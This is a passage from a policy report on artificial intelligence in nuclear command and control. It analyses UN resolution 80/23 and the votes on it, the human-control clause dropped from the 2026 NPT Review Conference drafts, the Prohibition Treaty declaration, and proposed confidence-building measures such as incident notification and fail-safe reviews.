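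Part of the preamble cites nuclear-armed states' own statements. It notes the 2024 statement by the United States and China on the decision to use nuclear weapons, and urges other states to make similar declarations. It also notes the broader promise about critical actions, which it attributes to France and Britain alone, although the United States had joined it in 2022.

The preambular paragraph on the technical limits of AI is less carefully written. It lists "cognitive and automation biases" as problems that affect training data and algorithm design. But automation bias arises in the people who use a system, so better data would not remove it. Switzerland abstained in a separate vote on this paragraph because it thought the drafters had confused general digital risks, such as malfunction and intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI.

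### How states voted

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 and submitted the draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The library record of the draft, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists ten more sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland.

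The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi and six nuclear-armed states voted against it. A month later, the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic joined the same eight states in voting against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

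| State | Vote on 1 December 2025 | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| United Kingdom | Against | Same as the United States |
| France | Against | Same as the United States |
| Russia | Against | Premature before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed the subject among themselves |
| North Korea | Against | Unknown |
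| Israel | Against | Unknown |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | States do not share an understanding of the concepts, and AI could improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Too narrow, and overlooks differences between nuclear-armed states |

India's reasons come from its explanation of vote in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript. The other states' reasons come from a summary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, published in January 2026 by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The summary is brief, particularly on China, and does not specify which of the other states' reasons China shared.

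On the same day, the Assembly adopted its yearly resolution supporting the ban treaty by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Mexico's text had almost the same number of supporters but only a fifth as many opponents. India's resolution on reducing nuclear danger passed by 117 votes to 50, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

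Many governments that usually vote with the Western nuclear powers on disarmament were evidently unwilling to vote against human control. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, opposed the resolution on the ban treaty but abstained on Mexico's. Its delegate praised Mexico's revisions and said Japan wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Japan's alliance with the United States may also have mattered, though he did not mention it.

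Five states opposed that day's general resolution on military AI, but France and Britain were not among them. Their objection was therefore to the text of resolution 80/23, not to discussing military AI at the UN.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

The Assembly's rules forbid sponsors to explain their votes on their own drafts. The explanations of vote therefore contain objections without official replies, and the replies have to come from Mexico's introduction, the wording of the resolution and the statements of other supporters. The sponsors' case rests on four premises:

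- AI can weaken human control of nuclear weapons and so make their accidental or unauthorised use more likely.
- A nuclear war would harm states that took no part in it.
- States that would suffer this harm are entitled to a say in preventing it.
- If nuclear-armed states publish policies on human control, the risk will fall.

#### Can AI weaken control?

The sponsors feared that AI could distort the information that reaches decision-makers and leave them less time to act on it. In the committee's debate, Mozambique said that most safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare", as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*. After the vote, Mexico's foreign ministry said that AI could increase the risk of accidental detonations and of decisions that no human had authorised, as reported in SinEmbargo's *La ONU respalda iniciativa de México* (2025).

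France, Britain and the United States replied that the text left out what AI could do for nuclear command. The resolution does omit this. The opportunities it mentions concern verification, transparency and other help with disarmament. It does not mention fewer false alarms or more resilient communications, two of the benefits that specialists expect. India said that AI could improve NC3 and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Even Switzerland thought the drafters could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

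The objection is weaker against the demand itself. The Assembly did not call for a ban on AI in nuclear command, and it assumed in paragraph 1 that some systems would use it. A state could keep people in charge and still get nearly all the promised benefits, except those that depend on removing people, such as communications software that reroutes messages faster than anyone could approve them. The word "oversight" leaves room for those. The sponsors could have met the objection with one more preambular sentence, though nobody outside the three governments knows whether it would have changed their votes.

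Egypt doubted that more concessions would have helped. It voted in favour, but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported the resolution. Egypt and Zimbabwe disliked the word "possible" in the title because they considered the risks real.

Pakistan complained that the resolution covers only command systems. Conventional weapons guided by AI could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces without involving any state's NC3. Pakistan has particular reason to worry about this because an Indian missile hit an air base near its nuclear command centres in May 2025. Egypt also wanted a broader approach, with states considering AI throughout the life cycle of nuclear weapons. The best answer to both is that a narrower text is easier for states to support. Switzerland said that the resolution had gained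 wider support because its author had given it a better focus. A resolution on every link between AI and nuclear risk would have covered conventional weapons that many supporters of the current one own or want.

#### Who would be harmed, and who may speak?

In the reported objections, no state disputed that a nuclear war would harm countries not involved in it. Two of the sponsors, Kazakhstan and Kiribati, have experienced such harm from nuclear testing. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan for forty years, and Britain and the United States tested them on islands that now belong to Kiribati. South Africa told the committee that most states had bound themselves never to acquire nuclear weapons, and that it was unjustifiable for these states to bear the consequences of nuclear weapons being used.

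The sponsors inferred from this that all states should have a say. Russia's reply that the Assembly was acting too early has some merit. Only nuclear-armed states know how their systems work, and a rule written without them may be impossible to apply. They would also have to carry out any agreement, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons has changed little in their arsenals without their participation.

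But no talks among the five on this subject were scheduled, so the "premature" objection could apply indefinitely. The resolution also does not prevent such talks, since paragraph 3 leaves every forum open. Both sides can cite the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, which is broadly consistent with Russia's preferred order. Non-nuclear states, including Mexico, then pressed for the article that commits every party to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

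Zimbabwe and Iran based their support partly on that article. Zimbabwe wanted the nuclear-weapon states to answer to the whole international community at the treaty's review conferences. This claim is stronger than the argument from harm because it rests on a bargain in which the other parties gave up nuclear weapons in return for a legal promise. The claim does not apply to India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty.

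The General Assembly's right to ask questions is also easier to defend than a right to set technical rules. The UN Charter expressly allows the Assembly to consider the principles of disarmament. In this resolution, it mostly asked questions and left each nuclear-weapon state to write its own policy.

Some supporters worried instead that rules for human control of nuclear weapons might make the weapons look acceptable. The sponsors tried to prevent this by repeating "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in three of the four operative paragraphs. Zimbabwe said that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use".

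#### Would published doctrine lower the risk?

A government that does not know whether its rival has automated retaliation may assume that it has and plan accordingly. If the rival publishes its rules, that fear may ease, and its own officers gain a standard they can hold software suppliers to.

Pakistan objected that nuclear-armed states differ in how they run their command systems and in how much they disclose. A state with a small arsenal may depend on secrecy to protect its weapons from a first strike, and an enemy who learned where people sit in the chain of command would know whom to attack. The drafters accommodated such states by making the reports voluntary and protecting national security, but this also gave every government a respectable reason to disclose nothing.

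India said the subject needed more deliberation because states did not share an understanding of the concepts. The resolution urged states to publish policies that use the undefined terms (paragraph 2) before it asked for common understandings (paragraph 3). Switzerland also thought the resolution neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

The weakest part of the sponsors' case is their assumption that openness lowers risk. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation is public, and it reassures nobody. A bare promise of human control also reveals little, because almost any government would make it. The useful part of paragraph 2 is the call to put the promise into operation. If a state published the minimum time its procedures reserve for human checks, other governments could ask about that number in later years and notice if it changed.

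### What the opposing votes mean

Bjertén and Varella, writing for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, see "grave danger" in the refusal of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies to support the resolution. The votes are poor evidence that these states intend to automate nuclear decisions. France, Britain and the United States voted against it but maintain a promise of human control that covers more than the launch decision. India abstained, but said in its speech on the vote that humans would take decisions on nuclear use.

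Mennesson and Harjani suggest that four of the five nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution because even a non-binding text can create expectations. This is plausible, though the three Western powers also voted against several other nuclear resolutions that autumn, so habit may partly explain their votes. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

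### The 81st session in 2026

When the First Committee met again in October 2026, delegations' positions were largely unchanged. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, insisted on human control of military AI, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Pakistan warned that AI was already identifying targets in war. The United States said that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain. In 2025, it had similarly said that trying to determine AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty, and had voted against the general resolution on military AI, as Bjertén and Varella report. Because this objection concerns the UN's role, rewording a resolution could not resolve it, although a better-balanced text might have met the reported US objection to resolution 80/23.

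India's wording shifted slightly. In 2025 it said that humans would take decisions on nuclear use, describing its own position. On 19 October 2026 it endorsed a principle that humans should take them, which reads more like a standard for all states. The 2025 wording comes from an automatic transcript.

The committee was voting on nuclear drafts by late October. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that it adopted Japan's annual disarmament text by 150 votes to 7, and UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026) reports that the full Assembly was expected to follow in early December. It remains unconfirmed whether Mexico proposed a successor to resolution 80/23, what changes it made, and how states voted on it. Paragraph 4 guaranteed a place on the agenda but did not require a new text. A year without one would not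 necessarily mean the sponsors had given up, since the United States had asked in 2025 for annual nuclear resolutions to come up only every second or third year.

It is also unconfirmed whether any nuclear-weapon state has published a doctrine in response to paragraph 2. The known statements of 2026 do not meet the request. India made its statement in a speech, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and gives no procedures. The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen in November was oral, and the American account of it concerned military decisions in general.

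## Treaty conferences and military AI summits

In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly left the search for common understandings on AI in nuclear command to existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. Two treaty conferences took up the subject in 2026. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference in New York, the president included a clause on human control in early drafts but removed it before the conference ended. In December, members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. Governments had also tried out similar wording at summits on military AI.

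### How the forums differ

Whether a clause on human control survives depends largely on which states take part, how they make decisions, and whether nuclear weapons are within the forum's scope.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | How a text passes | Nuclear weapons in scope? | Human-control clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States as sponsor, with others free to join | Each state decides whether to endorse | Only in the preliminary version | Cut before the launch |
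| REAIM summit in Seoul, 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, France, Pakistan, China | Each state decides whether to endorse | In one paragraph | Adopted, with four nuclear-armed states endorsing |
| General Assembly, resolution 79/239, 2024 | All nine | Majority vote | Not specifically | None |
| General Assembly, resolution 80/23, 2025 | All nine | Majority vote | Yes | Adopted, with no nuclear-armed state in favour |
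| NPT Review Conference, 2026 | The five nuclear-weapon states | Consensus | Yes | Removed from the draft |
| Prohibition Treaty Review Conference, 2026 | None | Agreement among members, which have all renounced the weapons | Yes | Adopted |

Under consensus rules, one participant can block a sentence no matter how many others want it. A majority vote can override objectors, who may then ignore the result. At a summit where each government chooses whether to endorse a text, an unwilling government can decline without blocking it. But sponsors who want many endorsements still have a reason to delete wording that might deter governments.

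### Military AI summits and the Political Declaration

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring governments together with companies, researchers and other groups. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, governments issued a Call to Action that stressed further dialogue and compliance with international law. On the last day, the United States published a preliminary version of its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It repeated the promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

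The United States had removed that promise by the time it opened the declaration for endorsement in November 2023. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that American consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion". No rival could veto the text, and the promise remained US policy. The most likely explanation is that the State Department didn't want to lose endorsements over a sentence about nuclear command. Fifty-eight states had endorsed the declaration by November 2024.

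The same wording gained more support at the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. Governments recognised a crucial need for human control over all critical actions in the summit's Blueprint for Action. More than 60 countries endorsed the document, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not endorse it.

The gain for nuclear policy was small relative to the number of endorsements, because three of the four nuclear-armed endorsers had written the sentence and only Pakistan was a new supporter. Pakistan's endorsement went well beyond its earlier call for a ban on autonomous weapons, but it abstained on resolution 80/23 the following year.

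China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint is harder to interpret, because the Blueprint dealt with many other aspects of military AI. China accepted the narrower Biden–Xi statement two months later, so it may have been willing to accept a clause about the launch decision but not one about everything leading up to it.

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. It is unconfirmed whether governments kept the nuclear paragraph there and, if they did, which nuclear-armed states endorsed it.

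### The General Assembly on military AI in general

Governments discussed military AI in smaller groups outside the UN before the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life and encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI.

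The resolution also asked the Secretary-General for a report, which appeared in 2025 as document A/80/78. The report focused on uses of military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, and its annex collected the views of governments, international organisations, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution in 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States voting against. Governments then held informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone discussed nuclear command there.

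The follow-up resolution won 49 more votes than resolution 80/23. Its broader subject probably made it easier to support, since a government could vote for it without taking a position on nuclear deterrence.

Su and colleagues argue that states could adapt many general measures on military AI to nuclear forces, though not easily. Training operators to understand the limits of their software would be useful in any command centre. China's 2021 position paper on military AI proposed that each state set up a mechanism to hold people accountable, which could also apply to nuclear command. General rules might also cover organisations that a nuclear rule would miss. For example, a subcontractor that makes parts for a warning system may use AI in its own work without thinking of itself as part of the nuclear forces.

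Other general rules would help little. Nearly all existing texts require militaries to use AI in line with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross has said it is "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons lawfully under those rules. Telling a state to follow this law when it uses AI in a nuclear strike would therefore not settle which tasks software may do before the strike. Su and colleagues suggest that states instead set red lines for how far and in what form AI may enter nuclear forces.

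### Human control in the Non-Proliferation Treaty drafts

The NPT has 191 parties, and diplomats from 130 states attended its review conference from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, was responsible for the draft outcome document. He circulated the first version in the second week, whereas delegations in 2022 did not receive a comparable text until the final week. Because he started early, readers can trace the clause on human control through five drafts.

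| Draft | Date | Wording on human control and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures against risks from emerging technologies |
| Rev. 1 | 13 May | Adds "in particular artificial intelligence" to the passage on emerging technologies |
| Rev. 2 | 17 May | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control"; measures to reduce AI risks |
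| Rev. 3 | 21 May | Only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| CRP.4 (final) | 22 May | The same general reference, with no mention of human control |

The zero draft also addressed the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces and interference with command and communications, two dangers that a promise of human control does not cover. Many delegations supported the clause, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted Viet to say explicitly that people must always control decisions on nuclear use. "Human control over nuclear weapons" could otherwise mean little more than guarding warheads and preventing unauthorised launches, which every nuclear-armed state already claims to do.

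Some delegations also thought the draft said too little about AI. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that Viet responded in Rev. 1 by naming AI as a particular risk. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among the supporters of some version of the clause. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

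A plenary session on 18 May shows how consensus worked against contested paragraphs. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), records a debate over a paragraph on nuclear sharing, the practice of stationing United States nuclear bombs in allied countries. Italy and the Netherlands asked Viet to delete the paragraph, and Germany preferred deletion to leaving it as it stood. Egypt supported the paragraph on behalf of the Arab Group, although the text did not fully reflect the group's views. Under consensus, the supporters could not call a vote to keep it. Viet kept a mild version in Rev. 3 and removed it the next day.

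On 19 May, Viet moved the talks behind closed doors. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how he stopped the UN broadcast and excluded campaigners and international organisations. Two days later, he circulated Rev. 3 without the clause on human control. The decisive conversations about the clause may have taken place in those two days, but outsiders have no record of them.

Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) compares Rev. 3 with the previous draft and finds that Viet had cut other measures that matter for human control. In Rev. 2, he had urged the nuclear-weapon states to keep their forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and to agree on notifications and data exchanges. In Rev. 3, he only asked them to "explore voluntary measures". Lower alert levels would have given officers more time to check an alarm.

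### Did Russia alone oppose the clause?

Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that Russia alone opposed the earlier drafts' language on AI in nuclear command. His account deserves weight because he knows the treaty well and compared the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph.

Sethi and Samudra confirm part of Rauf's claim. They report that Russia objected to the reference to human control and called it unnecessary, but they do not say that Russia was the only state to object. In its reports on the open sessions up to 15 May, the Arms Control Association names the opponents of several other paragraphs but mentions none for this one. That is consistent with Rauf's claim, but other opponents may have kept quiet because Russia had already objected.

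Russia may not have been the only obstacle. The clause disappeared during closed talks, and *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the drafts, although it does not mention AI among them. The replacement wording in Rev. 3 referred to discussing "risks and benefits", and the three Western powers had complained that resolution 80/23 left out the benefits. This is only a hint that Western views influenced the change, because the phrase is common in diplomatic texts about AI.

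Rauf writes that the AI language was dropped in the final version, but Elbahtimy's comparison of the drafts shows that Viet had removed it the day before. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the general reference to emerging technologies remained in the final draft, which it calls Rev. 4. There is good evidence that Russia objected, but it is unconfirmed that Russia was the only state to do so.

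Under the consensus rule, one objection was enough to remove the clause, so whether Russia was alone in objecting matters mainly for future talks. If it was, the clause's supporters have only one government to persuade. If other governments also objected but were content to let Russia be blamed, they would object openly once Russia dropped its objection.

Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep a commitment to human control as a bargaining chip. Their evidence for this is weak. They name only Russia as an objector, and the three Western powers had already made that commitment in 2022 without asking for anything in return.

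### The dispute over Iran

The conference instead failed because of a dispute over Iran. Paragraph 15 of the final draft included the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on language faulting Iran. According to diplomats who spoke anonymously to Flatoff and Kimball, Iran rejected that language and also objected that Viet had removed a passage about the US and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities.

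Viet chose not to put the draft forward for adoption, so no delegation had to block it formally. Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that other disagreements could also have prevented its adoption, and that Viet had weakened the text so much that many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared whether it passed. Rauf similarly sees the quarrel over Iran as the immediate trigger, but blames the deeper failure on the nuclear-weapon states' resistance to disarmament.

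None of these accounts of the last day lists AI as a reason for the failure, and Viet had already removed the clause by then. The United States said it had been ready to accept the final draft. If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute, the parties might well have adopted a document that did not mention human control.

Because of the failure, supporters of human control did lose a chance to question the nuclear-weapon states. Rev. 3 would have given each of the five a session on its national report at review conferences, and the UN disarmament office would have collected questions beforehand. Delegations could have asked the United States which actions it considers critical, or Russia how it controls its Perimeter system. In the final draft, Viet limited the arrangement to the next review cycle and moved the discussion to a "private plenary".

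On the last afternoon, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China opposed splitting the package, and Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either.

### The Prohibition Treaty conference

The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended in New York on 4 December 2026. According to the Associated Press, the parties warned in their declaration that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could "elevate the risks associated with ...". They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.

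The parties named early warning separately, which made it harder to argue that their concern begins only when a leader receives a briefing. However, they did not say in the reported wording what people must do at each stage to have real control.

The treaty has 75 parties. Twenty-six states that have signed but not ratified it also attended, along with 46 observers. Rauf's figure of 99 parties, from May, probably includes signatories.

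Agreement on human control was easy to reach because no participant had to change anything in its own forces. The nuclear-armed states that the parties were addressing did not attend. With their statement, the parties continue to press those states for human control after the demand was removed at the NPT conference. The parties also want nuclear weapons abolished, and they said in the same declaration that ending reliance on them at once "is imperative", so their call for human control can hardly be read as acceptance of nuclear deterrence.

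Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. She pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had extended compensation for test victims. The timing alone does not show that the conference caused either step. Both concern harm done decades ago, which a government can acknowledge without changing how it runs its nuclear forces.

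### Which forum could win over more nuclear-armed states?

A clause in an NPT outcome document would have mattered more than any text governments did adopt, because Russia and China would have had to accept it along with the three Western powers. It would still have been only a political commitment. NPT parties regularly dispute how much weight earlier outcome documents carry, and Viet's final draft merely "recalled" commitments that his early drafts had reaffirmed. The clause also would not have covered the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

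The parties will hold preparatory meetings in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, but their next opportunity is the review conference in 2031. By then militaries may have replaced their AI systems several times, and the consensus rule will still apply.

A voluntary declaration, like the one in Seoul, would avoid the veto. If it covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, China, Britain, France, Pakistan and India) could sign without going beyond their existing statements, since all six have endorsed that principle or a broader one. Russia, North Korea and Israel could stay out without stopping the others.

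A promise covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons would be weaker, because it would leave out the warning and advice that come before that decision. Only the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have endorsed the wording that covers all critical actions. Sponsors could offer the two promises separately in one document, so that China and India could accept the narrower one without weakening what the other four have endorsed.

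## Confidence-building measures: what is proposed and how each would work

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is meant only to keep other governments from misreading a state's nuclear arsenal. Unlike an arms limit, it does not take away weapons or options. A government can endorse human control over nuclear weapons once and never mention it again, but under a CBM it repeats an action, such as announcing each missile test, and its partners notice if it stops.

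Confidence-building measures (CBMs) can overlap with limits on nuclear forces and with pledges. De-alerting is partly a limit, because a state that takes missiles off high alert loses some readiness. Some lists of CBMs also include pledges not to automate launches, but these are only promises unless governments follow them with some regular exchange.

### Three Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct link between their capitals. It carried typed text rather than speech, so each leader could read a careful translation and think before answering. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft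 towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the aircraft for an American intervention.

The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is the closest precedent for a confidence-building measure on AI. Each side must tell the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date, so it still binds the United States and Russia, and it would cover many AI failures. But the side whose system fails decides whether the failure was dangerous enough to report. In November 1979, a training tape set off the American alarm, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter after newspapers reported it. The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in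 1983, which Stanislav Petrov dismissed, and kept it secret for years.

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and impact area. They send the notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which both governments staff around the clock. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending them. In November 2024 it also warned the United States before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range. Russia said it gave that warning about thirty minutes ahead.

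Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people monitoring for missiles. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but nobody passed the notice on to the Russian radar crews. The crews reported a possible missile, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

Nobody can show that any of the three agreements prevented a war. The evidence in their favour is that leaders used them in real crises and kept them going when relations were bad.

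### Proposals for AI

The fullest list of proposed measures comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, gathered ideas through interviews, panels and a tabletop exercise that the US State Department sponsored. They doubted that states would negotiate arms control for AI while its military benefits and risks were uncertain, so they looked for smaller steps. Their proposals fall into four groups: limits on the use of AI, standards for safety and responsible use, crisis communication, and education and shared knowledge.

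Within those groups, Wehsener and colleagues arranged the measures on twelve scales. Each scale runs from a step that one official could take alone to a step that needs several governments.

| Subject | Least effort and cooperation | Most effort and cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in NC3 | An official says the United States would not build an AI version of the Dead Hand | Nuclear-armed states sign a multilateral agreement |
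| Testing | The United States sets internal standards for nuclear systems and says it will follow them | Several states agree on standards, with inspections |
| Data poisoning | A department works with companies to detect attacks | Several states agree on security standards |
| Communication | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident | The US president calls Russian and Chinese leaders on a shared hotline |
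| Crisis response | One agency forms a team for AI incidents | Teams from several countries work together in a crisis |

The scales measure effort, which is a poor guide to value. The WhatsApp message would take almost no effort and might do more good in a crisis than a signed set of principles. One of the easiest proposals is for governments to acknowledge that AI systems can break and that nobody should treat them as perpetually reliable.

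UNIDIR's work on CBMs covers military AI in general. In a 2023 study for the institute, Ioana Puscas divided the risks that such measures might address into problems of the technology (safety, security and how people interact with it) and dangers to international security (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation). This division helps delegations match measures to risks. Testing standards, for example, do little to prevent miscalculation if the software works but a rival misreads its purpose.

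Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) addressed the most prominent recent appeal, the Rome Declaration, to governments and AI developers. They call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command but do not define "reckless". They also want nuclear-armed states to review their safeguards, allow more time for decisions, improve crisis communications and prevent cyber operations against NC3.

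The declaration's signatories are only partly known. The official text carries no names. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former political leaders among the signatories. *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a notice from The Elders, a group of former leaders, identifies two, both Nobel Peace Prize winners: Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that more than 200 people attended the assembly in July 2026, including specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it is unconfirmed whether those specialists signed. None of these sources names a government as a signatory.

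*Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary by Nikita Gryazin, turns the appeal into more specific steps. Gryazin argues that a treaty would take years, so states should start with CBMs and develop practices that could later form the basis of a treaty.

### How each mechanism would work

| Mechanism | What states exchange | Misreading it could prevent | What it reveals | How a state could abuse it |
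|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | Agreed meanings of terms | Governments think they agree because they use the same word | Very little | Insist on a definition that exempts its own systems |
| Published doctrine | Rules on what people must do before a launch | A rival assumes that retaliation is automatic | Part of the chain of command | Publish a rule and ignore it |
| Risk assessments and testing standards | Types of failure and ways to test for them | A rival assumes that software is untested | Some weaknesses and gaps in expertise | Look for faults to exploit |
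| National fail-safe reviews | The fact and scope of a review | A rival fears that a hacker could cause a launch | Possibly that something needed fixing | Announce a review that examines nothing |
| Incident notification | A short message after a failure | An accident looks deliberate | That a fault occurred and when officers noticed it | Pass off an attack as an accident |
| Restraint from attacks on NC3 | An undertaking, perhaps with a list of sites | Spying or a conventional strike looks like the start of a nuclear attack | What the listed sites do | Shield conventional headquarters by calling them nuclear |
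| Longer decision time | Lower readiness, or rules on waiting | A false alarm passes for an attack because nobody had time to check | The readiness of its forces | Restore readiness in secret |

Wehsener and colleagues propose shared definitions of AI applications. A glossary could reveal disagreements that rivals might otherwise not notice for years. In a 2018 paper for the talks on autonomous weapons, China included in its definition of such a weapon that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few militaries would want a weapon like that, so a ban using the definition would forbid almost nothing. The P5 have shown that they can finish a joint glossary, having published one of more than 200 nuclear terms in 2015, with China leading the work. Where governments cannot agree on a definition, a glossary could print both meanings side by side.

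Both the General Assembly, in resolution 80/23, and Wehsener and colleagues want states to explain their doctrine. Meetings between officials would be more useful than publication alone, because the other side could ask questions. Gryazin suggests voluntary exchanges on national principles for human control, which should at least require that decision-makers know which assessments came from AI, can challenge them, and have the time and authority to disregard them. A government could announce, without giving away anything an enemy could use, that its nuclear briefings label all AI-generated material.

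States could compare testing methods without handing over software. Technical specialists at the 2023 exercise insisted that common standards need not reveal sensitive methods. In a loose precedent from December 1962, Pentagon official John McNaughton publicly described the coded locks the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. Better Soviet safeguards were in America's interest. The same reasoning applies to tests that catch false alarms, though a list of tests may also show a rival which failures nobody has thought to test for.

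A fail-safe review is a country's own check that its safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons still work. The United States held one from 1990 to 1992 under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has long urged other nuclear-armed states to do the same, and the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly wants the reviews to cover manipulation by AI. In Gryazin's version, reviewers would check whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether a named person is responsible, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. They would repeat the review as the software changes.

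Such a review improves safety at home even if no other state knows about it. To reassure rivals, the government has to publish something, but it could publish the review's questions and keep the answers secret. Rivals could then at least see whether the review covered AI in early warning or only the locks on warheads.

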